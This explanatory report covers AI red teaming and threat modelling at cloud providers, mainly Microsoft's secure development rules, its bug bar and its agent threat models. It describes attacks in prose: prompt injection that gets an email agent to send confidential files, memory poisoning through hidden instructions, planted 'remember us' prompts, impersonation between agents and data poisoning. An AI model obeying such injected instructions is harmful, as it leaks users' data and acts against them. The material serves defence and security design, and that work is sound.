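# AI red teaming before release at cloud providers: scope, threat models and limits

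## What AI red teaming is and where it falls before release

In AI red teaming, people look for flaws in an AI system by acting as attackers or as ordinary users who run into a failure. Cloud providers such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon, which rent out computing and host AI for their customers, test their own products this way before release.

Cloud providers host AI in three layers: models, which a customer's software can call over the internet; platform services, which customers use to build and run their own applications on top of a model; and finished applications, such as a writing assistant inside an office suite. Microsoft red-teams all three, according to its voluntary *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025).

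Customers share these layers, so a weakness in one hosted model can pass into the many applications that may rest on it. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* points out that behaviour seen once in a million interactions may occur thousands of times a day in a worldwide service, a figure that assumes billions of interactions a day. Hosting does help the defender in one way, because the host of a closed model can roll out a fix to every user at once, whereas nobody can recall a model that the public has already downloaded (*International AI Safety Report 2026*).

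The term "red team" comes from military exercises. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colour to an 1812 Prussian war game in which red pieces stood for the enemy. *Why Red Teams Play a Central Role in Helping Organizations Secure AI* (Fabian and Crisp, 2023) dates the term to American simulations of the early 1960s, where red meant the Soviet Union. Computer security practitioners adopted the practice in the 1980s. Microsoft founded its AI Red Team in 2018, at first to look only for security vulnerabilities. Google first publicly described its AI team in July 2023, in the report by Fabian and Crisp, which their colleague Venables introduced as the company's "first AI Red Team report".

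Official definitions are broad. NIST, the US standards institute, defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* in its glossary as structured testing for flaws and vulnerabilities, often in a controlled setting and with the developers' cooperation. The *Glossary of Terms* from NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, includes harmful or discriminatory output among those flaws. Providers use the term differently. Google generally reserves it for end-to-end simulations in which the tester plays an attacker with a particular goal, and uses "adversarial testing" for narrower work such as looking for individual bad prompts. Microsoft applies it both to security flaws and to what it calls responsible AI harms, meaning harmful or illegal output. Majumdar and colleagues report no consensus on scope, structure or how to judge the results. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC registered a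 project for a technical specification, including definitions, only in April 2025. A customer therefore learns little from a provider's statement that it red-teamed a product unless the provider also explains what the testers attacked and what they were trying to achieve.

### An email assistant and how it can fail

Suppose a provider is building an assistant that summarises email. When a user asks what came in overnight, the software combines the new messages with the developers' instructions and the user's question, and sends it all to a language model, which writes the summary.

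Conventional software keeps commands separate from data. A language model receives both in one stream, as Microsoft explains, so a stranger's text can act as an instruction. Prompt injection is input that exploits this to make the model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its developers' or user's. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person typing, who might tell the assistant to disregard its rules. In indirect prompt injection, which Microsoft also calls cross-prompt injection (XPIA), the attacker hides instructions in material the assistant will process, such as an email that the user later asks it to summarize. Fabian and Crisp describe a similar attack in which a phishing message contains invisible instructions for an AI filter to classify it as legitimate, and the phisher loses nothing if the attempt fails.

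A jailbreak is input that gets a model to produce content its safeguards are meant to block, such as a threatening letter. Jailbreaks and prompt injection overlap, since an injected instruction can also ask for forbidden content, but they usually harm different people. An indirect injection targets a user who was only reading their email, whereas a user who jailbreaks a model gets the content they wanted.

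An AI assistant that summarizes messages can fail even without an attacker. It may leave out the only important message or invent a deadline, and a user who trusts the summary will act on it. In its guidance, Microsoft asks designers to plan for this kind of overreliance as well as for deliberate attacks.

If the next version can search files and send replies, it is an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by using tools and taking several steps. An injected instruction that could previously only spoil a summary might now make the agent send a confidential document to the attacker.

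Security engineers would look for the weakness at a trust boundary, a point where data or commands pass from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one. In *Perform secure design review and threat modeling*, Microsoft tells developers that they may need to treat data crossing such a boundary as untrusted, and validate or block it. An email assistant can't block email, because its job is to read it. It also can't easily validate a message, because an instruction to a model looks like any other sentence. Microsoft (2026) makes the stronger claim that "AI systems collapse these boundaries" in an article on adapting its development rules to AI.

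### Four practices that resemble it

AI red teaming most closely resembles penetration testing, in which a tester tries to break into a defined system and reports the weaknesses that let them in. With the email assistant, a penetration tester would check whether one customer's login opens another customer's mailbox. A red team in the older security sense starts from an attacker's goal, such as reading the finance director's mail, and takes whatever route works, including deceiving an employee. AI red teaming also tests for harmful output, which penetration testers do not normally cover, but it often uses a narrower range of methods. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, describes a 2023 competition at the hacker conference DEF CON, where thousands of people signed up to test eight language models, mainly by typing prompts. CSET reports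 that some experts think such prompting is closer to stress testing than to traditional red teaming.

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule, so anyone can put the same questions to two models and compare the scores. Red teamers adapt their attacks to the system they are testing and need not decide beforehand what counts as a failure. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), by Microsoft's red team, distinguishes the two partly because benchmarks measure known kinds of harm, while a new model may bring harms for which nobody has written a test. For example, the newest models might be more persuasive than earlier chatbots, so the team had to work out how someone could use that persuasiveness maliciously.

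*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) points out that automated approaches blur the line between red teaming and benchmarking. In Microsoft's measurement pipeline, for example, one AI model plays a hostile user and another judges the resulting conversations, following instructions that human experts wrote. Staff compare the second model's judgments with human ones, adjust the instructions, and calculate metrics from the results. Microsoft tries to separate the two practices by purpose, using red teaming to identify risks and systematic measurement to evaluate them.

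Dangerous-capability evaluation measures how much a model could help someone do serious damage. Microsoft tracks three such capabilities in its most advanced models: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with disruptive cyberattacks, and advanced autonomy. It can release a model that it rates low or medium risk with appropriate safeguards, but one that it rates high or critical needs further review and mitigation first. Red teaming as companies now practise it does not establish how much a model would help. According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), the exercises end once harmful content appears, and the reports rarely include a baseline for what a motivated person could do with an ordinary web search. If the email assistant wrote out a dangerous recipe, a red teamer would report it, while a capability evaluator would check whether the recipe got anyone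 further than a search engine would have. For that check, it makes more sense to test the underlying model than the assistant.

Bug bounties differ from red teaming mainly in who does the work. The company pays outsiders for flaws they report, usually in products already on sale, and the outsiders choose where to look. Microsoft has extended its bounties to AI products. A bounty hunter would normally use the email assistant after release, as a customer does, while an internal red team can ask for an unfinished build and the engineers' help understanding it.

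### From design to release

Microsoft's secure development lifecycle (SDL) is a series of security steps that runs from a product's design to its release and maintenance. It has been mandatory across the company since 2004, according to Microsoft's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Microsoft divides the work into five phases (requirements, design, implementation, verification and release), each with mandatory checks and approvals. Staff training comes before these phases and monitoring comes after. The email assistant might go through such a process as follows, with details taken from Microsoft's published rules.

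The product team begins by writing down what the assistant will do and whose data it will handle. *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) describes how Microsoft's central security team assigned a product an adviser at this stage, known internally as the "security buddy", who stayed with it until release.

The next step is the threat model, a structured account of what an attacker could target, by what route and with what effect. Microsoft recommends a meeting of at least two hours with the engineers building the system, the product's owners, security specialists and people good at breaking software. The group usually spends the first hour agreeing on how the system works. It draws a diagram of where data flows and marks the trust boundaries. It can then check the diagram against STRIDE, a list of six kinds of threat such as spoofing and tampering,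 though Microsoft warns that the list doesn't replace thinking like an attacker.

A well-written threat describes the attacker, the conditions the attack needs, what the attacker does, and how the attack affects people. For example, anyone who can send the assistant's user a message might place instructions in an email. If the user then asks for a summary, the assistant could give a false one or, in the agent version, leak mail. The team rates the threat's severity and records it in the system where it tracks its other work. Microsoft has published guidance on machine-learning threats since 2019 and now has specific instructions for threat models of AI systems.

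The engineers then build the assistant and its defences. They might mark text from outside senders as untrusted, limit which tools the model can call, and require the user's approval before any message is sent. Microsoft assumes the model will sometimes misread what it should do, so it recommends measures like these to limit the damage. The engineers also test whether each defence works, which is narrower than red teaming because they already know what they are checking for.

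A red-team operation, meaning one engagement against one or more products, takes place once there is something to attack. At Microsoft, developers generally do the manual red teaming of products not designated high risk, and their work is reviewed in a launch readiness assessment. High-risk products go to the AI Red Team, which is independent of the product teams. An assistant with access to private mail could plausibly be classified either way. The classification matters because a team that attacks its own design may share the assumptions that went into it.

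If the provider picks the independent team, its members send hostile messages to test mailboxes and watch what the assistant does with them. They also use the assistant as a hurried employee would, and try languages other than English, which Majumdar and colleagues say most AI testing neglects. Automated tools then generate many variations of the attacks that worked. The team reports its findings to the product team, which decides which problems are serious enough to fix and fixes them.

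A repair may fix only part of a problem. Google says that some attacks on AI systems "may not have simple fixes". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers prompt injection against major models released between May 2024 and August 2025, with ten attempts allowed. The success rates that developers reported fell over time but stayed relatively high. The team may therefore have to remove a feature, or ship it with a known weakness and limit the harm that weakness can cause.

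Before release, someone outside the product team should check whether the assistant is ready. In the SDL of 2005 this was the Final Security Review, which the central security team conducted two to six months before the software was complete. Reviewers re-examined bugs that the product team had reclassified as harmless to security, and major versions also underwent penetration testing. Lipner and Howard wrote that finding every remaining vulnerability "would clearly be infeasible". The review showed management how well the software was likely to withstand attack. Reviewing months ahead suits AI products poorly. Microsoft acknowledges that model updates, new tools and changes in agents' behaviour now outpace traditional reviews, so the assistant that customers use in the spring may differ from the one that reviewers saw in the autumn.

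The provider releases the assistant gradually, starting with internal test environments. Operations staff watch for misuse, the product team collects complaints, and a security response centre handles reports from outside. Microsoft's AI Red Team also retests some released products when a new attack technique appears or an event such as an election makes failures more serious. What these teams learn should go into the next threat model.

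Lipner and Howard evaluated the original SDL by comparing the rate at which outsiders discovered vulnerabilities in software that had gone through the process with the rate in software that had not. The rate was significantly lower for software that had gone through it. A list of red-team findings is weaker evidence, because it doesn't show how many flaws the team missed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that red teams frequently miss bugs, particularly when they have little access or few resources, and that results can change with the testers, their instructions and the number of attack rounds. Evidence about the providers' programmes has to show both whether they find flaws that an attacker could exploit and how many they miss.

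## How machine-learning threats were added to secure development

In November 2019 Microsoft extended its SDL to machine learning with a taxonomy of failures, a guide to threat modelling, and a supplement to its bug bar, the list of flaw types and severity levels that staff use to decide what to fix and how soon. Part of the problem was that researchers had written more than 200 papers in two years on attacks against machine learning without using consistent terms. According to Microsoft's *Solving the challenge of securing AI and machine learning systems*, this made the research less useful to the engineers and incident responders who needed it.

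*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) sorts 17 kinds of failure into two groups. Eleven are intentional failures caused by an attacker, for instance by altering an input so that a model misreads it. The other six happen without an attacker. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded only for moving a box may knock over a vase on the way.

Siva Kumar and colleagues, from Microsoft and Harvard, tried an early version of their list of machine-learning failures on Microsoft's own teams and 23 outside partners. Software developers and lawyers often interpreted the failures as familiar attacks such as data theft. To show where the two differ, the researchers noted whether each of the eleven attacks violates the usual rules on access, and judged that seven do not. Someone who copies a model by querying it sends the same kind of request as a paying customer, so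 a system that only checks logins would not detect the copying.

### Training data and its suppliers

In *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) told engineers to change how they think about trust boundaries and assume that attackers have already compromised both a model's training data and whoever supplied it. A model's behaviour comes from its training data, so anyone who can alter the data can change the product without touching its code. The threat model should therefore include the databases that hold training data and the machines that host them.

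Suppose the provider of the email assistant also trains a spam filter on messages that users mark as junk. Those users now supply training data, and some of them may be spammers. Marshall and colleagues would have the team ask how it would detect tampering with the data, and whether it could trace a bad record to where it entered. The team should also know whether it could isolate the bad records and retrain the filter, or return to an earlier version.

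They called data poisoning, the corruption of training data, the greatest security threat in machine learning at the time, because developers relied on unvetted public datasets and had no standard way to detect or stop an attack.

Customers with legitimate access were another concern, particularly for cloud providers. A business could build an application on a rented facial recognition service and use it to produce deepfakes. Marshall and colleagues therefore wanted teams to know which customers could reach a model and how quickly the teams could cut off a customer's access.

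### Three threats and their conventional parallels

Security engineers and data scientists usually have different skills, so Marshall and colleagues tried to give them a common reference. For each attack, they listed a parallel in ordinary software, a severity and mitigations.

They divided data poisoning into two types. In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants to cause a particular mistake, such as getting a malware detector to block a legitimate antivirus program. They rated this critical and compared it to an attacker secretly controlling a computer inside the company's network and feeding altered data to systems that trust it. In indiscriminate poisoning, the attacker wants to ruin the data. In their example, an attacker breaks into a reputable website from which a company collects oil prices. They rated this important, one level below critical, and compared it to a denial-of-service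 attack on a valuable asset.

The advice for both types is to measure the training data daily and raise an alert if its distribution shifts, to filter out suspicious records, and to choose training methods that tolerate some bad data. Even a small amount of malicious data can do a lot of damage. Siva Kumar and colleagues cite an experiment on a model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin. Malicious records made up 8% of the data and changed the predicted dose by about 75% for half of the patients.

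In model stealing, the attacker queries a model many times and uses the answers to build a copy. Researchers copied a credit-risk model from the online service BigML this way with 1,150 queries in ten minutes. The copy has commercial value, and it also lets the attacker test attacks without the provider seeing the failed attempts. If the model detects malware, for example, the attacker can look for files that fool the copy and then use them against the original. Marshall and colleagues rated the severity of model stealing as important for models used in security and moderate for others. They advised returning as little detail as legitimate users need, for example by rounding confidence scores. This would probably slow copying but not prevent it. They were unsure which traditional security threat model stealing paralleled, and suggested read-only tampering or the disclosure of valuable information,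 followed by a question mark.

The entry on software dependencies covers a conventional threat, in which the attacker ignores the model and exploits a flaw in a web server or in a library that the product relies on. The severity depends on the flaw and can be critical. The mitigation is to follow the existing SDL. Marshall and colleagues added that it was still easier to break the software beneath a model than to attack the learning itself. A team that addressed only the new threats would therefore have left the easier route open.

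### Evidence that engineers used the guidance

Siva Kumar and colleagues report that the taxonomy led Microsoft to change its development process across the organisation, and that all its engineers building machine-learning systems "now have a threat model" to apply before deployment. This could mean that every team had completed a threat model, or only that every team had guidance on writing one. Microsoft said the guidance was already in use, but didn't say how many teams had used it or what they had changed.

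The published documents are good evidence of what Microsoft told its engineers to consider, but they can't show whether the engineers did so. That would take completed threat models or records of design changes. The documents also can't show whether the guidance made products safer, since none of those from 2019 compares vulnerability rates, as Lipner and Howard did for the original SDL. The trial with outside partners helped Siva Kumar and colleagues learn how people would use the taxonomy, but not whether using it prevents attacks.

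Microsoft still listed all three documents in its index of security engineering guidance in 2026, the year it revised the SDL again for newer AI systems.

### Shostack's review and the Berryville analysis

Adam Shostack, a threat-modelling specialist, reviewed the set in *Threat Modeling Thursday* (2020) on the Shostack + Friends Blog. He was glad that Microsoft was still investing in threat modelling and thought the task was very hard, but had several criticisms.

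Shostack's most telling objection concerns an example in which an attacker adds noise to an X-ray so that a model reads a normal scan as abnormal. Siva Kumar and colleagues say the attacker needs no special privileges. Shostack argued that the attacker would need permission to put the altered image back into the hospital's image store, and that tampering with a file is already a traditional form of misuse. He thought a diagram showing the system and the attacker's position would have made this clearer.

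He is right about the X-ray, although the original claim holds for a system that accepts files from anyone, such as a spam filter. The taxonomy's entry on poisoning has the same weakness. Siva Kumar and colleagues say poisoning breaks no access rules. That was true of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that any Twitter user could corrupt because it learned from its conversations there. But in the threat-modelling guide's oil-price example, the attacker breaks into the supplier's website. Whether an attack needs unauthorised access depends on the product's design, so a single yes or no for each type of attack can mislead an engineer.

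Shostack was also surprised to find so little on bias, such as facial recognition that works less well for some racial groups. None of the six unintentional failures listed in the documents is specifically about bias, and the only review question that mentions biased data is about trolls. He thought the questions about harm to customers relied too heavily on the experience with Tay, and three of the eight do concern trolling or bad publicity. He acknowledged that Microsoft may have dealt with bias elsewhere in its release process.

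Microsoft's guidance keeps the existing method of drawing trust boundaries but adds a default assumption. Engineers should assume that the supplier of their training data has been compromised, and plan how to recover. A careful threat model would already consider where the data came from, but a team could include the supplier in its diagram without making that assumption or planning for recovery.

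Finally, Shostack feared that the long lists of review questions would encourage teams to leave threat modelling to a security adviser at the end of a project. This seems only partly fair, because Marshall and colleagues wrote the guide for security design reviews. But many of their questions are in the present tense, as if the system already existed. Shostack suggested rewording them so that a team would ask how it *will* know if someone poisons its data.

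In January 2020 the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, a research group that wanted security built into machine-learning systems from the start, published *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues, 2020). The paper divided a generic system into nine components and listed the risks to each, 78 in all. Thirteen of these concern raw data. McGraw (2021), in *Security Engineering for Machine Learning*, called data the most important aspect of machine-learning security, and the two groups largely agreed on that point.

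The Berryville analysis includes the diagram that Shostack found missing from Microsoft's documents, and it is aimed more clearly at the start of a project. Dark Reading's *Architectural Analysis IDs 78 Specific Risks in Machine-Learning Systems* contrasts it with earlier work, most of which dealt with protecting systems already in use.

Shostack still doubted that engineers would find the list easy to use. In the Shostack + Friends Blog's *Threat Model Thursday*, he pointed out that some risks overlap. For example, the list separates the confidentiality of raw data from its storage, although poor storage can expose confidential data. Some entries describe what an attacker might do, while others describe the consequences of a failure, such as legal trouble. He compared the list with STRIDE, which a team can go through in a meeting, and expected working through 78 risks to be a much longer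 project. He concluded that the list was "an analysis, rather than an analytic tool", though someone could build a tool from it.

Microsoft's list of eleven attacks falls somewhere between the two. It is short enough for a meeting and includes mitigations, but engineers have to work out where in their product each attack could happen. Later work by the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML) fits Shostack's description. BIML has since published a version for large language models with 81 risks, and presents it as a baseline for studying the design of a particular system.

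### From the Threat Matrix to MITRE ATLAS

The Berryville Institute also contributed to the next catalogue, the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix. Microsoft released it in October 2020 with MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, and eleven other contributors including IBM and Nvidia. It was mainly for security analysts, who watch for attacks on a company's systems, whereas the 2019 documents were for engineers, policymakers and incident responders. Microsoft reported that security analysts generally saw attacks on machine learning as a future problem, and that 25 of the 28 businesses it surveyed said they lacked the right tools to secure their systems.

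Analysts already used ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of methods intruders use against computer networks, so the new matrix copied its layout. Each column is a tactic, a goal the attacker has at a given stage, and the entries below it are techniques for achieving that goal. An analyst can follow an attack from the first break-in to the final damage, which is difficult with a list of separate threats.

Siva Kumar and colleagues had illustrated their taxonomy mostly with academic experiments, but for the matrix Microsoft and MITRE selected techniques that they had judged effective against machine-learning systems in actual use. Mikel Rodriguez, who directed machine-learning research at MITRE, argued that a red team needs to work from real threats, because anyone who tries to imagine every possible vulnerability will "never get anywhere". However, a catalogue of known attacks is less help with attacks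 that nobody has yet tried or reported.

Microsoft's own experience had already changed its view of how attacks fit together. It had found that attackers used stolen copies of models to work out how to evade the originals, rather than stealing them for their own sake, and that they combined attacks on models with ordinary methods such as phishing.

MITRE, Microsoft and several new partners released a second version in 2021 and renamed it ATLAS, short for Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems. In *MITRE ATLAS Takes on AI System Theft*, Eidson quotes a MITRE manager who said the project needed a stronger name to be more widely adopted. The first ATLAS data contained 16 tactics, 30 techniques and 13 case studies (MITRE, 2021). Fourteen of the tactics came from ATT&CK, so most of the attackers' goals were already familiar from conventional intrusions. MITRE still maintains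 the catalogue and numbered one data release 2026.07.

Limited evidence suggests that Microsoft used ATLAS on its own products. Siva Kumar told Eidson that the company had automated parts of ATLAS to assess critical AI systems continuously, and that doing so had given the company a clearer view of their security. He did not say how many flaws the assessments had found.

Microsoft also began to rank the threats by likelihood in *Best practices for AI security risk management* (2021), which introduced a risk assessment for AI systems and warned that relying too much on academic research into attacks on models "oversimplifies the problem in practice". In the assessment's sample ratings, poisoning has a low likelihood and a high impact, while extraction, which covers model stealing, has a high likelihood and a low impact. The 2019 guide had called poisoning the greatest threat because of the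 lack of defences. The two documents don't necessarily conflict, since a rare attack can still be the worst one. Microsoft advises organisations to draw up their own ratings with security architects, machine-learning engineers and AI red teamers.

### How the bug bar changed

Microsoft uses the bug bar to decide how severe a flaw is. Andrew Paverd, a research manager at Microsoft, described how the company handles reports from outsiders in The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *Hunting for AI Bug Bounty* (2024). The Microsoft Security Response Center (MSRC) first reproduces the flaw, then assesses its severity with the product's engineers. The engineers start on a fix at the same time, and the most severe flaws take priority. Assessing severity requires judgement as well as looking up a category, because the MSRC also considers how easy the flaw is to exploit.

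The supplement *AI/ML Pivots to the Security Development Lifecycle Bug Bar* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) listed nine threats. It covered malicious acts that would lead to a security incident or a fix, but not accidental failures. Siva Kumar and colleagues wrote at the time that the bug bar rated each vulnerability. The copy now online describes the threats without rating them and refers readers to a newer classification from the MSRC. Shostack had asked for version numbers on documents like these so that people could discuss them precisely, and the missing ratings support his request.

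Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) describes three new categories that the MSRC introduced in August of that year. Inference manipulation covers attacks that change a model's response to a particular request, including prompt injection. Model manipulation covers poisoning during training. Inferential information disclosure covers attacks that use a model's answers to work out secrets such as its training data or its system prompt (the standing instructions from its developers). The older category of information disclosure still applies if a thief copies a model from a badly configured storage account.

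Microsoft's classification does not count getting an instruction into a model's input as a vulnerability unless it substantially changes what the model does. It also does not count a wrong answer unless someone can produce it consistently by altering valid input and it demonstrably affects security. A flaw is out of scope if the manipulated response reaches only the attacker, which would exclude many jailbreaks.

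Microsoft later revised the classification and made the ratings more specific. The table shows five kinds of flaw as they appear in the 2019 threat-modelling guide and in that revision. Membership inference means working out whether a particular record, such as a patient's, was in the training data.

| Flaw | 2019 guide | 2023 classification | Later revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Critical if targeted, important if indiscriminate | In scope if it could affect other users | Critical if it affects other users, low if only the attacker |
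| Prompt injection | No separate entry | In scope if it affects other users | Critical or important if it exposes another user's data or performs privileged actions for them; otherwise a content issue |
| Model stealing | Important for security models, moderate for others | Depends on how confidential the model is | Critical if the model is confidential, low if it is public |
| Membership inference | A privacy issue, with no security rating | Depends on how confidential the data is | Moderate if the data is confidential, otherwise low |
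| Extracting the system prompt | No separate entry | Depends on how confidential the prompt is | Out of scope |

In the revision, the rating for prompt injection depends on how much the victim has to do. Suppose a hostile message makes the email assistant send private mail to an attacker. The flaw is rated critical if the assistant processes new messages automatically, with no action by the user, and important if the user has to click on something first.

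The two versions treat a hostile message that only makes the assistant write a false summary differently. In 2023 Microsoft gave a higher severity to manipulated responses that other users would see, which would include this summary. In the revision, Microsoft classifies an attack that only changes the model's output as a content-related issue and assesses it separately under its responsible AI principles. The flaw would no longer be rated on the scale from critical to low, although the user might still act on an invented deadline in the summary.

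The classification also affects which flaws outside researchers have a reason to look for. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* pays for flaws rated moderate or higher in the consumer versions of Copilot, its AI assistant. A critical case of inference manipulation earns up to $8,000, compared with up to $30,000 for a critical flaw that lets an attacker inject code. Content-related issues and leaked system prompts normally earn nothing. Researchers can still report harmful content to Microsoft, and a flaw that doesn't qualify for payment may still get fixed. Microsoft's *Exciting updates to the Copilot AI bounty program* (2025) added the company's bug bar for online services to the program, so that Microsoft would assess Copilot flaws by the same standards as those in its other online services.

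In September 2025 Microsoft removed model manipulation from the bounty awards, to match the MSRC classification. Data poisoning, which its engineers had in 2019 called the greatest threat, no longer had its own category. The programme's revision history gives no other reason for the change. Another possible reason is that outsiders can rarely show that they have poisoned a commercial model without harming it. We can't infer from the change whether Microsoft's own teams still test for poisoning.

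Other exclusions depend on who built the faulty part. Researchers who find a flaw in an OpenAI model that Copilot uses should report it to OpenAI. In the separate bounty for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for office software, Microsoft excludes vulnerabilities in agents that users have created with an insecure design, so a business that builds its own agent can't count on bounty hunters to look for its mistakes.

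## How threat models changed for assistants and agents

In 2019, Microsoft's engineers were thinking mostly of models that classified or predicted things. An attacker could corrupt the training data or alter an input, usually causing a wrong answer, such as a misread X-ray. Microsoft's threat-modelling guide from that year called data poisoning the greatest threat. It had no entry for prompt injection, which doesn't apply to classifiers because they take no instructions for an attacker to override.

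When a language model reads email and uses tools, attacking it by prompt injection is easier than poisoning its training data. The attacker only has to send a message that a user's assistant will read, and can reword it if it fails, whereas poisoning requires getting bad records into the training data and waiting for the provider to train on them. Prompt injection also gains the attacker more, because an agent can act on the injected instruction with its user's permissions.

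These systems are also harder to reason about because the same email can lead to a correct summary on one run and a harmful action on the next. Engineers therefore have to consider a range of behaviour instead of one path through the code. Microsoft warns that training models to be helpful also makes them inclined to comply with attackers. Once a model has tools and memory, one such mistake can spread to other parts of the system.

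In February 2026 Microsoft still listed data poisoning among the attacks that traditional threat models miss, and gave the example of a login system that an attacker has trained to admit anyone with a picture of a raccoon with a monocle. But when Microsoft's AI Red Team looked back on a year of attacking deployed agents, in *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026), it called indirect prompt injection its most reliable way to break in. This is good evidence that indirect prompt injection works, but weaker evidence that poisoning matters less, because a red team attacking a finished product has little chance to tamper with its training data.

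### The six areas of SDL for AI

Microsoft's revision of its development rules, called SDL for AI, covers six areas. Yonatan Zunger, the company's deputy chief information security officer, announced it in February 2026 and promised practical guidance on each area "in the coming months". The table shows the main threat behind each area and what guidance had appeared by early December.

| Area | Threat it addresses | Detailed guidance since February |
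|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | Attacks and accidents that older methods overlook | Yes, a method and a shorter version for other organisations |
| Observability | Compromises that look like normal operation | Yes, five steps for development teams |
| Memory protection | Hostile instructions or private data that persist between conversations | Yes, a post and a set of recommended controls |
| Agent identity and access | Agents that have too much access or pretend to be other agents | In part, through product features and advice in other guides |
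| Model publishing | Release of a model that nobody has properly reviewed, or that someone has altered | Unclear; related guidance is for organisations that download models |
| Shutdown | An agent that keeps acting after something has gone wrong | Apparently only brief recommendations |

Observability means being able to tell from a system's records what it did and why. Conventional monitoring detects errors and delays, but a successful prompt injection may cause neither. Microsoft therefore wants teams to record the prompts and responses, where each piece of text came from and what level of trust the system assigned it, which tools the agent called, and what permissions it had. The records should cover whole conversations, because some attacks develop over many harmless-looking turns. If a team can't reconstruct what an agent did, the system "may not be ready for production". Because the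 logs will contain a lot of private mail, the team needs rules on who can read them and how long to keep them.

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes two products for managing agents' identity and access. Entra Agent ID gives each agent an identity that other systems can verify, which makes it easier to trace an action to the agent responsible. The Agent Control Specification lets a company set rules for which agents may use which tools, and under what conditions. Administrators can also block an agent or revoke its access.

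The same report lists "reliable shutdown mechanisms" among updated SDL practices. Petri's *Microsoft Introduces AI Containment Strategies for Secure Enterprise Adoption* describes later guidance that also recommends a way to shut agents down quickly. Microsoft does not seem to have published a dedicated guide to building a shutdown mechanism. Such a guide could help engineers, because an agent that stops halfway through a task may have sent only some of its messages, or may leave a second agent working on an instruction that no longer applies.

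Zunger presented SDL for AI as a way of working and argued against treating security policy as a checklist, because AI products vary too much for fixed requirements. This approach may well suit the engineers, but it makes the process harder for anyone else to check. An auditor can tell whether a team completed a required step much more easily than whether it adapted guidance well.

### Threat modelling an email agent

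Suppose the email assistant can now search its user's files, send replies, remember facts between conversations and ask a separate research agent to look things up on the web. A team following the method that Microsoft published in 2026 would identify what it wants to protect before considering any attacks. These assets include private mail, the user's trust in the summaries and the integrity of the agent's actions on the user's behalf. The team would also decide what the agent must never do, however useful it might be. For example, it might forbid the agent from sending a confidential file outside the company without approval.

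The next step is to map the system as it actually runs, which may differ from the design documents. The software that assembles the prompt needs the most attention, and it now adds stored memories to the instructions and emails. Microsoft wants teams to treat this software as a separate security boundary. The map should also show which tools the agent can call, when it acts without being asked, and where a person has to approve something. Many failures occur in the gaps between components. For example, the email agent's developers might assume that the research agent filters hostile web pages, while the research agent's developers leave that to whoever uses the results.

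Only then does the team work through misuse. It asks who might attack, what they want, and how the agent could help them.

The simplest case is tool misuse. A hostile email gets the agent to search the user's files and send one to the attacker. Each tool works as its developers intended, so there is no faulty code to find. The team can limit the damage by giving the agent access to fewer files and restricting where it can send them.

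Permission escalation is more likely when agents delegate work to one another. Suppose a coordinating agent can grant access to payroll records, and a compromised email agent falsely claims to be acting for the finance department. If the coordinator doesn't check the claim, the attacker gains access that the email agent never had. Microsoft's Red Team compares this to the "confused deputy" problem in conventional security, in which someone tricks a trusted program into misusing its authority, though here the attacker needs only ordinary language. The remedy is for each agent to prove its identity cryptographically and for the coordinator to ignore any role that an agent merely claims.

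Memory poisoning lets an attacker delay the effect of an attack. Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026) describes a hypothetical case, based on flaws that three outside researchers reported, in which a user opens a shared document containing hidden instructions. The instructions have no effect until days later, when an unrelated conversation triggers them and the assistant stores a memory that causes it to pass the user's schedule to the attacker from then on. By then the user has probably forgotten the document, and an investigator who looked only at the later conversation would not find the cause.

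Outside research laboratories, companies already try to plant memories in AI assistants for commercial reasons. Microsoft found more than 50 different prompts, from 31 companies in 14 industries, hidden behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on the web. The prompts instructed the user's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Microsoft's count doesn't show how many assistants complied.

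One agent can pass malicious instructions to another. In an example from Microsoft, an email agent asks a research agent to look something up. The research agent retrieves a page with hidden instructions and passes the text back. The email agent treats the reply as trusted and forwards sensitive documents to outsiders. A team that examined only incoming emails would miss this route.

The team also considers accidents. For example, a user might assume that the agent checks the recipients of a reply when it doesn't.

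### Ranking the threats and limiting the damage

After listing the threats, the team must decide which to deal with first. Risk managers have traditionally multiplied a threat's impact by its likelihood, and Microsoft's 2021 sample ratings gave both. In 2026 Microsoft rejected this method for very large services and told teams to set priorities by impact alone. Likelihood then determines the kind of response. A rare but severe failure can go to a human reviewer, whereas a frequent one needs an automatic control.

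The argument for this is partly about scale, since even a very rare failure can recur every day in a worldwide service. But a team could account for that by multiplying the impact by the expected number of failures, which is

expected daily harm = interactions per day × probability of failure × harm per failure.

The stronger reasons to distrust the calculation are that nobody can estimate the probability of a new attack well, and that an attacker who finds a one-in-a-million weakness can exploit it deliberately. But an agent with access to mail, files and memory may face dozens of high-impact threats, so ranking by impact alone does little to help the team choose among them.

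The team then builds its defences into the design. It marks outside text as untrusted, restricts the agent's tools, requires approval for risky actions, limits the addresses the agent can contact and checks what the agent sends. According to Microsoft, some risk will remain in AI systems, whereas traditional threat modelling assumed that engineers could remove a risk completely. If the team can't defend a feature without unacceptable harm to people, it should reconsider the feature.

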